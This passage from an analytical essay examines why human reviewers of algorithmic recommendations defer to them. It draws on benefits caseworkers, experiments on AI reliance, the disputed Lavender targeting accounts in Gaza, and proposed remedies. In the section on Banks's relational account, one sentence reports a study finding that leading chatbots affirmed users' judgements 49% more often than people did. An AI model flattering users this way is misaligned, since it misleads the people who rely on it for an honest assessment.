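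| | Traceable | Untraceable, equally careful | Untraceable, less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| Overrides that create an error | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Errors that remain | 90 | 70 | 110 |

The careful and careless caseworkers have the same override rate, but in the careless case the office would have done better with no review. An assessor can check directly for a loss of effort by comparing the two rules on how long caseworkers spend on their first judgements and how often those judgements are right. For this comparison, the caseworkers have to know which rule applies before they open the file.

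### When fear makes people use AI less

Exposure can also push people away from the machine. Almog (2026) found this in a field experiment very like the visibility test, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. He hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "oven", and told them that an AI was right 85% of the time. After making a first choice for each image, workers saw the AI's recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could keep their answer or switch.

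Each worker earned $10 and had a chance of a second job at double the rate. That chance depended partly on a score from a human resources specialist. For a randomly chosen group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker was. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everybody knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be in another session with the same AI.

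Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was hidden and in 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy was also lower when reliance was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. The visible workers spent about 10% longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at deciding when to switch. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their strong track record made no difference.

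Almog also tested what the workers were afraid of. He let them choose a compliment for their public feedback. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI, the share who chose to be praised for confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They seem to have feared that switching would make them look unsure of themselves. The fear had some basis. When Almog later asked rehired workers to evaluate one another, they marked a person down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

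His model explains how visibility could push people either way. Let *p* be how sure the worker is of her own answer, and κ the probability that the AI is right. If the evaluator cares only about accuracy, she should switch whenever *p* is below κ. If the evaluator also dislikes reliance on AI, she switches only when

*p* < κ − λ,

where λ is the penalty for relying on the AI, measured in accuracy. With κ at 85% and λ at 10 points, a worker who is 80% sure keeps her answer even though the AI is more likely to be right. In an office that punishes overrides, λ is negative. If it is −10 points, a caseworker who is 90% sure of her own judgement still gives way to a system that is right 85% of the time. Either way accuracy suffers, because she is no longer simply choosing the answer that is more likely to be correct.

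The managers in the bonus experiment penalised people for going against an AI, whereas Almog's evaluators penalised them for going along with it. One possible reason is that Almog's evaluators saw how often a worker had abandoned her first answer, which looks like weakness, while the managers saw somebody reject advice. The jobs also differed, and a freelancer's evaluator has no stake in the AI's success. Almog mentions the judges who used algorithmic recommendations differently when public scrutiny increased before an election, but points out that their career incentives changed at the same time, so that study can't isolate the effect of wanting to look good.

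An assessor running the visibility test may therefore find that overrides fall when they become untraceable, which would suggest that caseworkers had been overriding partly to look independent. The two fears can cancel out in an office's average. If one team's override rate rises from 2% to 9% when overrides become untraceable, and the rate of another team with the same number of cases falls from 9% to 2%, the average stays at 5.5% and the test seems to show that being watched has no effect. Separate results for each team would show both changes.

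Almog's design also suggests a way to keep caseworkers careful during the test. He hid how much people relied on the AI but left their accuracy visible. A supervisor could receive each caseworker's accuracy score without learning which recommendations she had overridden, although a supervisor with only a few files might work out which ones.

### Overseers who would rather not know

An overseer can avoid disagreeing with a system by not finding out what is wrong with it. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Chan recruited 2,512 people online, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). For each pair of unemployed borrowers, an AI rated one as having less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants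 could choose whether to see the prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, whether to see an explanation of it.

About 80% of participants looked at the risk scores but only about 45% looked at the explanations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid, as Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* explains. Those with a stake in repayment were more likely to look at the risk scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This difference nearly vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants seem to have been avoiding the discovery that a profitable recommendation was also discriminatory, rather than extra reading in general.

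The explanations participants avoided would have affected their decisions. When explanations revealed that race and gender had contributed to a borrower's high risk rating, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal allocation, against the AI's advice.

Chan's participants had money at stake, rather than trouble with a supervisor. But a caseworker who is afraid to override the AI has a similar reason not to look for errors, because if she notices one, she must choose between trouble at work and a bad conscience. If she never opens the income records, she won't privately disagree with the AI, so the tests will have no disagreement to detect. This lends some support to the conjecture that frightened overseers gradually stop checking, though Chan didn't test it.

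The office could show the relevant records automatically for a random half of claims and leave caseworkers to open them in the other half. If overrides rise when the records appear automatically, some of the agreement depended on caseworkers not looking at them. But a caseworker who leaves a record unopened isn't necessarily avoiding the truth. In a second experiment that didn't involve fairness, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when they would have helped. After people received private information that made the explanation more useful, the amount they would pay for it fell by 25.6%, but it rose by 23.7% if somebody first walked them through the reasoning. Some caseworkers may need only that kind of guidance.

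Choosing not to learn about a bias is also poor protection from blame. Altiorem reports that, among participants who had a stake in repayment and accepted biased recommendations, third parties imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to learn about the bias.

### What feelings of responsibility reveal

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt an easier test, which is to ask overseers how responsible they feel for the outcome and assume that those who are only going through the motions will say they don't feel responsible. In the study, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. In each one, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the actions on offer. An AI had greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two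 or one. In the last situation every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

People with only one option felt much less responsible than everyone else, but people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. A caseworker always has two options on her screen, accept and override, so she may well report feeling responsible whether or not she would dare to override. A questionnaire of this kind could identify overseers who believe they have no choice, but it would probably miss those who are afraid to override.

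Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, although no employer was there to punish them. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because rejecting every action couldn't resolve the situation. An assessor should therefore check whether rejecting a recommendation would accomplish something before concluding that overseers are afraid to do it.

### Twenty seconds per target

Much of the concern about empty human oversight comes from accounts of Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock says it scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to or be close to a militant group. The military can set a threshold above which people become potential targets.

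For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the system. They said that the military relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

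The military disputes this account. A military source told JNS, in *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, that Lavender cross-references intelligence and that being listed in it doesn't make anyone a target. He described five stages: intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a possible reassessment in real time. He was responding to *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor in which 24 anonymous Israeli personnel describe the bombardment. He said they typically recounted only the first stage. The film-makers answer that some of their sources took part in final authorisations, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026).

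If the officers' account is right, speed and the rules explain how errors could get through, whatever the officers felt. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas. Abraham's sources said that nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence or why the machine had marked a target. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name also has little chance to come to believe that the recommendation is wrong, and unless he believes that, he can't be deferring out of fear.

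Some evidence points to pressure for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, accuses Israel of genocide and cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why there hadn't been 5,000. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* cites the officers' testimony as evidence that commanders demanded a continuous stream of targets. Such demand could easily lead to 20-second checks, but it doesn't show what would have happened to an officer who rejected a name.

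The officers' remarks suggest motives other than fear. In Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, which carries the Guardian's report, the officer who described the 20-second checks claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and said the procedure saved a lot of time. That describes a job that required almost nothing of the officer. Another, who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier, which sounds more like relief than fear. The interviewees in *NAZA* are similarly mixed. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that some wanted to help destroy Hamas, some feel guilt and others saw themselves as cogs, but that the film is mostly about how the system worked, not why people took part.

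The testimony is limited evidence even about the procedure. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film shows no independent verification and that its 24 witnesses speak about different subjects, so they don't necessarily confirm the same facts. The witnesses' anonymity isn't evidence that they were afraid to reject targets, since Netanyahu has demanded the prosecution of those who spoke.

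An inquiry with access to military records could settle part of the dispute by finding out how long each of the five stages took, how many names people rejected at each one, and what became of officers who rejected many. If lawyers and commanders threw out most of the wrong names, the 20-second check mattered less than it seems. But if everyone relied on the stage before, five approvals may have been little better than one. The inquiry could also remove Lavender's scores from a sample of the old files, give the files to new officers, and see how many names they reject. That would show what a careful reader could have noticed, but not what the original officers believed when they approved the strikes.

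## Make it safe to disagree with the system

An office that finds its caseworkers deferring out of fear can make overriding easier and less risky for them, increase the blame for accepting a mistake, or both. Under the threshold formula (V + k)/(V + F), one change may have no effect until another is made. In this invented office, a caseworker receives 9 units of blame for a mistaken override (V) and 1 for following a mistake (F). Every override also carries a fixed burden of 2 (k), half from a long form and half from a target for agreeing with the system.

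| Remedy | V | F | k | How sure she must be before she overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 2 | She never overrides |
| Equal paperwork | 9 | 1 | 1 | She never overrides |
| Equal paperwork and no agreement target | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Protection for good-faith overrides | 3 | 1 | 2 | She never overrides |
| Checks on agreements | 9 | 3 | 2 | 92% |
| All of these | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |

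With protection alone, a caseworker who is certain of an error still loses 2 by overriding but only 1 by keeping quiet. A manager who tried only protection and saw no new overrides would be wrong to conclude that nobody had been afraid.

### Equal paperwork and no agreement targets

The office could require a one-minute explanation of every decision, whether the caseworker agrees with the software or overrides it. Or it could keep its 20-minute form and require it for 1 in 20 decisions, picked at random after the caseworker has decided. Either way, a caseworker with 40 claims a day spends an average of 40 minutes a day on explanations. If only overrides need the long form and she overrides 2% of recommendations, she spends an average of 16. Both options take 24 minutes more, but she can no longer avoid the form by agreeing with the software.

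Some agencies do the opposite. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help screen reports about children, and it requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, lists this among the measures that researchers should evaluate. The requirement may stop some careless overrides, but explanations alone may not improve judgement. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) report the finding stated in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. If that holds for caseworkers, the office should keep the form short and expect it to remove a deterrent, not to make anyone more accurate. The most likely failure is that caseworkers paste the same sentence into every box.

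Dropping an agreement target takes almost no administrative work, but managers lose a quick way to spot a caseworker whose decisions are erratic. They could still track the override rate for the whole office and assess individuals on how many of their rechecked decisions were right. The case for this remedy relies on examples such as naviHealth's 1% target, because nobody has published a comparison of the same overseers with and without a target.

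Pressure can also continue after the target is dropped. A supervisor may keep a private tally or, as at naviHealth, ask why so many people are appealing. Colleagues may keep up the pressure too. In the experiment in *Would I regret being different?* (2025), people felt more regret when they had gone against their group's norm about using AI. When the norm favoured AI, their regret did not differ significantly depending on whether colleagues or superiors had set it. Caseworkers who have spent years learning that sensible people follow the score may keep teaching this to newcomers.

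### Protection for good-faith overrides

Aviation has a model for this called just culture. FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol wants to spread an open incident reporting system across Europe* describes it as a system in which pilots, mechanics and others can report errors without facing discipline, unless somebody wilfully disregarded safety. The benefits office could similarly promise not to penalise a caseworker for an override that turns out to be wrong, if she could reasonably defend it from the file as it stood at the time.

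The promise has to cover bonuses, appraisals and transfers as well as formal discipline. In the bonus experiment by Kremer and his colleagues, managers paid people less for overrides that turned out well, and no disciplinary rule would have prevented that. Somebody outside the caseworker's chain of command should decide whether an override was reasonable, because her supervisor may be the person she fears.

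Protection can go too far. If a caseworker can be harmed by an acceptance but not by an override, then V and k are zero, the threshold is 0%, and she will override at the slightest doubt if she thinks only of herself. The office should therefore judge acceptances by the same standard as overrides. It must also be free to retrain people whose overrides are poor, as most of the bail judges' were in Angelova and colleagues' study.

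The main drawbacks are the time it takes to investigate disputed overrides and the slower removal of poor reviewers. When the remedy fails, it is usually because nobody believes in it. A caseworker has little reason to trust a written promise until a colleague has made a mistaken override and kept her job, her shifts and her bonus.

### Checks on agreements as well as overrides

An office whose written policy treats all mistakes alike can still make caseworkers afraid to override the system if it checks overrides more closely than acceptances. Suppose a caseworker receives a penalty of 10 for every mistake the office discovers. Supervisors read nearly all overrides and so discover 90% of the mistaken ones. They discover mistaken acceptances only when claimants appeal, which happens 10% of the time. The expected penalty is then 9 for a mistaken override (V) and 1 for a mistaken acceptance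 (F), as in the table.

Rechecking acceptances corrects this. To raise the share of mistaken acceptances it discovers from 10% to 30%, the office would have to recheck about 22% of all acceptances, chosen at random. For the frightened caseworkers who accepted 9,710 of 10,000 recommendations, that means about 2,160 files, or 360 hours at ten minutes each. The office could avoid this extra work by reading fewer overrides instead. If it discovered only 10% of mistaken overrides, V and F would both be 1 and the threshold would be 50%. But any remaining fixed burden would then matter more, and caseworkers would have less reason to be careful about any decision.

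The checks also help managers interpret their agreement rate. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be a formality. Rechecking a random sample of approvals can distinguish the two, provided that the checker doesn't know what the system recommended or what the caseworker decided. Otherwise the checker may defer too, perhaps for the same reasons.

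### A second reviewer

If each of two caseworkers catches 20% of the system's errors and their catches are independent, the pair will catch 36%. But if both miss the same 80% because they fear the same supervisor, the pair will catch only 20%, and the second caseworker will add nothing. Independent caseworkers also reject more correct recommendations between them when either one's objection is enough to override the system. If each rejects 1% of correct recommendations, the pair will reject almost 2%. In 10,000 recommendations of which 1,000 are wrong, the second caseworker then corrects 160 more errors and introduces about 90 new ones.

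An experiment for NASA suggests that people may not gain even that much from working with someone else. In *Automation*, Skitka had 144 students fly simulated flights, some alone and some in pairs. An automated aid told them when to act, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges could not. They followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no difference, nor did an order to verify each instruction or the word "Verify" displayed beside it. Only explaining the two kinds of error that people make with automation helped. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but it did not help with the events that the aid failed to announce.

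The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a second reviewer who works through the file separately. People sharing a task also tend to make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a study in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) applied the idea to people who cross-check a machine.

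A second reviewer is therefore most promising when she doesn't know she is the second, hasn't seen the first decision and reports to a different manager. An office that can't afford this for every claim could reserve it for recommendations to stop payments. Training about automation errors is cheaper, but it does little against fear. The benefits agency shouldn't leave this training to the software company. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the deployer's staff are the ones prone to it.

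### Reading the scan twice

Changing the order of the work can protect an overseer even when her decision is wrong. In 2026, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues followed their earlier juror experiments on radiologists with another, published in *Nature Health*. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a patient with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

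In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and reached the same conclusion both times. The error and the injury were the same in both versions. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percentage points.

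AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the lower figure is close to what the researchers found for cases without any AI. The second reading therefore removed roughly all of the extra penalty for contradicting a correct machine. Baird describes that penalty as an incentive not to disagree, which leads to needless scans and worry for patients. Combined with the 50.0% of jurors who blamed a radiologist for agreeing with a mistaken AI, the new figures lower the threshold for contradicting the AI from about 60% to 51%. This assumes that a second reading doesn't change the blame for a shared mistake, which nobody has tested.

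None of this shows that double reading improves diagnosis. No radiologist read a scan in the experiment, and the hypothetical radiologist missed the bleed both times. The researchers only presume that double reading improves accuracy, because a first reading without the AI should prevent anchoring, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* Their theory is reasonable, since Bernstein says in the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that his team has found that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they didn't make without it. He also says that reading twice takes longer and that the effect of different workflows on diagnosis needs more research.

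A radiologist with 60 scans a day who spends two extra minutes on each loses two hours. A hospital could save much of that time by asking for the second reading only where the AI disagrees with the first. But she would still have to start every scan without the AI's result, so she couldn't use its flags to decide which patients to look at first. A hospital might also adopt the practice for its legal value and let the first reading become cursory.

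In the benefits office, the equivalent is for caseworkers to record a judgement before they see the score, which can also serve as a test for hidden disagreement. If this were routine, a caseworker who overrides the system could show that she reached her view independently and reconsidered it after seeing the score. But a caseworker who writes "continue the payments" and then approves stopping them has created evidence against herself. That might push her to act on what she saw, or it might teach her to guess the score and record her guess instead.

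### A channel for reporting faults

A caseworker who notices that the system confuses people with the same name can help all the affected claimants at once if she can report the fault safely. Safe reporting gives her something useful to do besides overriding the system, and it gives managers the information they need to repair or suspend it. Reporting the fault doesn't change V, F or k for the claim in front of her.

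In 1997, freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to a presentation by Civil Aviation Administration Denmark (2007). In 2001, parliament made reporting compulsory but gave those who reported immunity from penalties. It was also an offence to breach their confidentiality, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. A paper from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, described a clear improvement in reporting after two years.

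This is before-and-after evidence, and more reports don't necessarily mean safer flights. But reporting changed direction twice, each time as one would expect if exposure deterred people from reporting. Dekker and Laursen (2007) say in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* that reports elsewhere also drop dramatically or stop when something, for instance court proceedings, threatens to expose the people who report.

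The comparison is limited because a pilot usually reports an event that is over, while the caseworker's claimant may lose her income before anyone reads the report. A manager could also use the channel to discourage overrides, by telling staff to accept the score and send in a form. The office therefore needs a deadline for answering each report and somebody with the power to pause the affected kind of recommendation. Staff will probably stop reporting a fault if repeated reports change nothing.

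### Whether less blame makes people careless

Several of these remedies reduce what an overseer stands to lose, so the objection that fear of blame keeps officials careful applies again. That objection is about effort, which the threshold leaves out. Suppose V and F are both 4, and a careful reading cuts her chance of a mistake from 10% to 4%. The reading lowers her expected blame by 0.06 × 4, or 0.24. If she weighs the effort at 0.15 on the same scale, she reads carefully. Halving V and F keeps the threshold at 50%, but the reading now lowers her expected blame by only 0.12, which is less than the effort, so she skims.

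An office worried about carelessness should therefore even out the blame, where it can, by raising F, the blame for wrongly agreeing with the system, rather than lowering V, the blame for wrongly overriding it. Checking more agreements raises F and rewards overseers for paying attention, whereas immunity lowers V but may not reward attention.

Some evidence suggests that having to answer for one's work reduces automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the same kind of flight simulation and found that students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Not every form of accountability helped, and making an overseer account for her speed or her agreement rate may make her oversight worse.

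Professional pilots responded differently. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of them that they would be accountable, their performance didn't change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Later work hasn't settled the matter. Wilkins, in a thesis that cites the student experiment, found surprisingly little research on accountability between people and automation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability and other factors.

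Researchers outside automation distinguish accountability for one's process from accountability for the result. A caseworker accountable for her process must explain how she reviewed the file, while one accountable for the result is judged only on whether the claimant got the right decision. Psychologists long favoured process accountability, arguing that people who fear for their results become anxious and rigid. It also seems kinder to an overseer, because a sensible override that turns out badly doesn't count against her.

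*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference in performance between people held accountable for their process and those held accountable for their results. Process accountability worked better in simple tasks and outcome accountability in complex ones, but only three of the experiments used simple tasks, and findings varied widely among experiments of each type.

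The largest relevant study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different rules in a forecasting tournament over ten months, with 137 questions about world events. Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who weren't. Those who answered for their accuracy beat those who answered for following good forecasting practice, and their lead grew over time, but the second group shared knowledge in ways that helped others more. Combining the two rules led to better accuracy than accountability for good practice alone, and better knowledge sharing than accountability for accuracy alone.

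Forecasters had no boss who wanted a particular answer, and they eventually learned what had happened, which a caseworker often doesn't. A mixed rule would still suit the benefits office. The office could judge each caseworker's results over a hundred or so rechecked decisions, where luck largely evens out, and ask about her process when a single decision goes wrong. She would then have a reason to get claims right without fearing any one honest mistake.

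### Green's proposal to put the burden on institutions

Green thinks repairs of this kind address the wrong problem. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that most evidence shows people cannot do the oversight these policies assign to them. As a result, the policies make bad systems look respectable and leave frontline staff to take the blame. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators, and the department disciplined two of them.

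Under his proposal, an agency couldn't use an algorithm for important decisions until it had completed two stages:

1. The agency justifies the algorithm in writing. It shows that the use crosses no ethical red line, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on human discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must produce evidence that they can. Green suggests laboratory tests with laypeople, then with professionals, and continued monitoring after the launch.
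2. The public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

The default assumption would be that oversight doesn't work. That is much better than asking for a job description, and it would make a head of department answer for buying the system.

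Fear of blame is hard to reproduce in the scheme's laboratory tests, though. A layperson who tests the fraud score in a laboratory has no supervisor, no appraisal and no colleagues who lost their bonuses. She may override the score freely, and the agency would then have evidence, gathered in good faith, for oversight that fails in the office. Only monitoring after launch could detect this, and by then the agency has invested money and its reputation in the system.

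Green also wants to reduce the blame on staff who miss a system's errors when nobody had shown that they could oversee it. That is fair to the staff, but if it lowers F while mistaken overrides are penalized as heavily as before, it makes deferring more attractive. With V at 9 and k at zero, cutting F from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold for overriding from 90% to about 95%. To avoid this, the same leniency would have to cover mistaken overrides.

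Another objection is that studies and hearings take time, and claimants meanwhile live with whatever errors the existing procedure makes. The agency would also be producing the evidence for its own purchase, and a council may have no one who can find the weak points in it. A further objection is that better training and design could make the burden unnecessary. Green in effect answers this one. He expects training and design to help somewhat, but argues that even perfect overseers would only make an unjust system run more smoothly.

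### Banks's relational account

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the law and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine, and that the quality of oversight depends on relations among people. She draws on the organisational scholars Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that expertise, in fields from radiology to policing, exists in the interactions through which people do their work. If they are right, an overseer's ability to judge a recommendation depends on whom she can talk to about it.

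Banks emphasises the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken the relationships between colleagues. A precise-looking score may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague, and chatbots are poor substitutes, since a study Banks cites found that leading models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. She recommends that professionals maintain their relationships even when these involve conflict, and work with developers on the system itself.

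A benefits office could hold a weekly meeting about disputed claims, attended by someone who can change the software. A caseworker who hears three colleagues doubt the score for claimants with common names learns that the fault is real and that she isn't alone in noticing it. That might make her less afraid to disagree with the score.

But relationships can also add to the pressure to defer. The supervisor who resents overrides is one of the people around the loop, and the finding that people regret departing from a group's norm suggests that a close team could enforce deference more effectively than a distant manager. Frequent discussion can also make it unclear who decided what. Banks argues her case without testing whether offices with better relationships catch more errors, and an inspector would struggle to measure what she describes. Planting errors and rechecking samples could at least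 show whether the meetings had helped.

### When the remedies fail

An office should decide in advance what would count as failure, because a manager who has just paid for six remedies will be reluctant to see it. Kasneci and Kasneci, who call oversight without the practical capacity for independent judgement "fictional human oversight", recommend setting concrete thresholds at which an organisation must withdraw a system. The benefits office might decide to act if, after six months, caseworkers still catch fewer than half of the planted errors, or still override far more often when nobody can trace it to them. It would then have to restrict the system, stop using it, or let it decide openly. Green's scheme for choosing between people and algorithms offers a starting point:

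| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | People only |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Restricting the system makes sense when its errors are concentrated. The office could switch off the score for claimants who share a name with somebody else, or withhold doubtful recommendations. This fails if the errors are scattered, or if supervisors start to treat a missing score as a sign that the claim is safe to refuse.

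Abandoning the system can lead to more errors in claims. In the earlier example, caseworkers alone made 80 errors in every 1,000 claims, while the system made 64, whether it worked alone or with reviewers who were too afraid to override it. Without the system, reviewers would no longer fear overriding it, but the office would make 16 more errors per 1,000 claims. Abandoning it might still be right if its errors fell mainly on one group, or if the decision called for discretion that a score can't supply.

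Openly automating the decisions would produce the same 64 errors as review by frightened caseworkers, but the office would no longer pretend that people were exercising judgment. It would take the caseworkers' names off the decisions, tell claimants that a machine had decided, and spend the salaries on people who hear appeals. Where data protection law permits such decisions, claimants generally gain rights to an explanation or a challenge that they might not have had with a nominal reviewer. A named senior official should answer for the system's errors, and the agency should repay what it wrongly withheld. Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer whose options a system restricts can become a scapegoat, and removing powerless overseers would at least prevent that.

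The objection to removing frightened reviewers is that they may still catch some errors. In the earlier signal detection example, removing the frightened caseworkers would add 110 errors in 10,000 recommendations, perhaps including some of the most blatant. An agency can also find it easy to accept responsibility in general when public money covers the compensation. These worries matter most for decisions to stop a family's payments, because the family may be harmed before an appeal succeeds. The office could automate decisions to continue payments, as long as it stops a payment only with the agreement of a reviewer who has shown that she will refuse.
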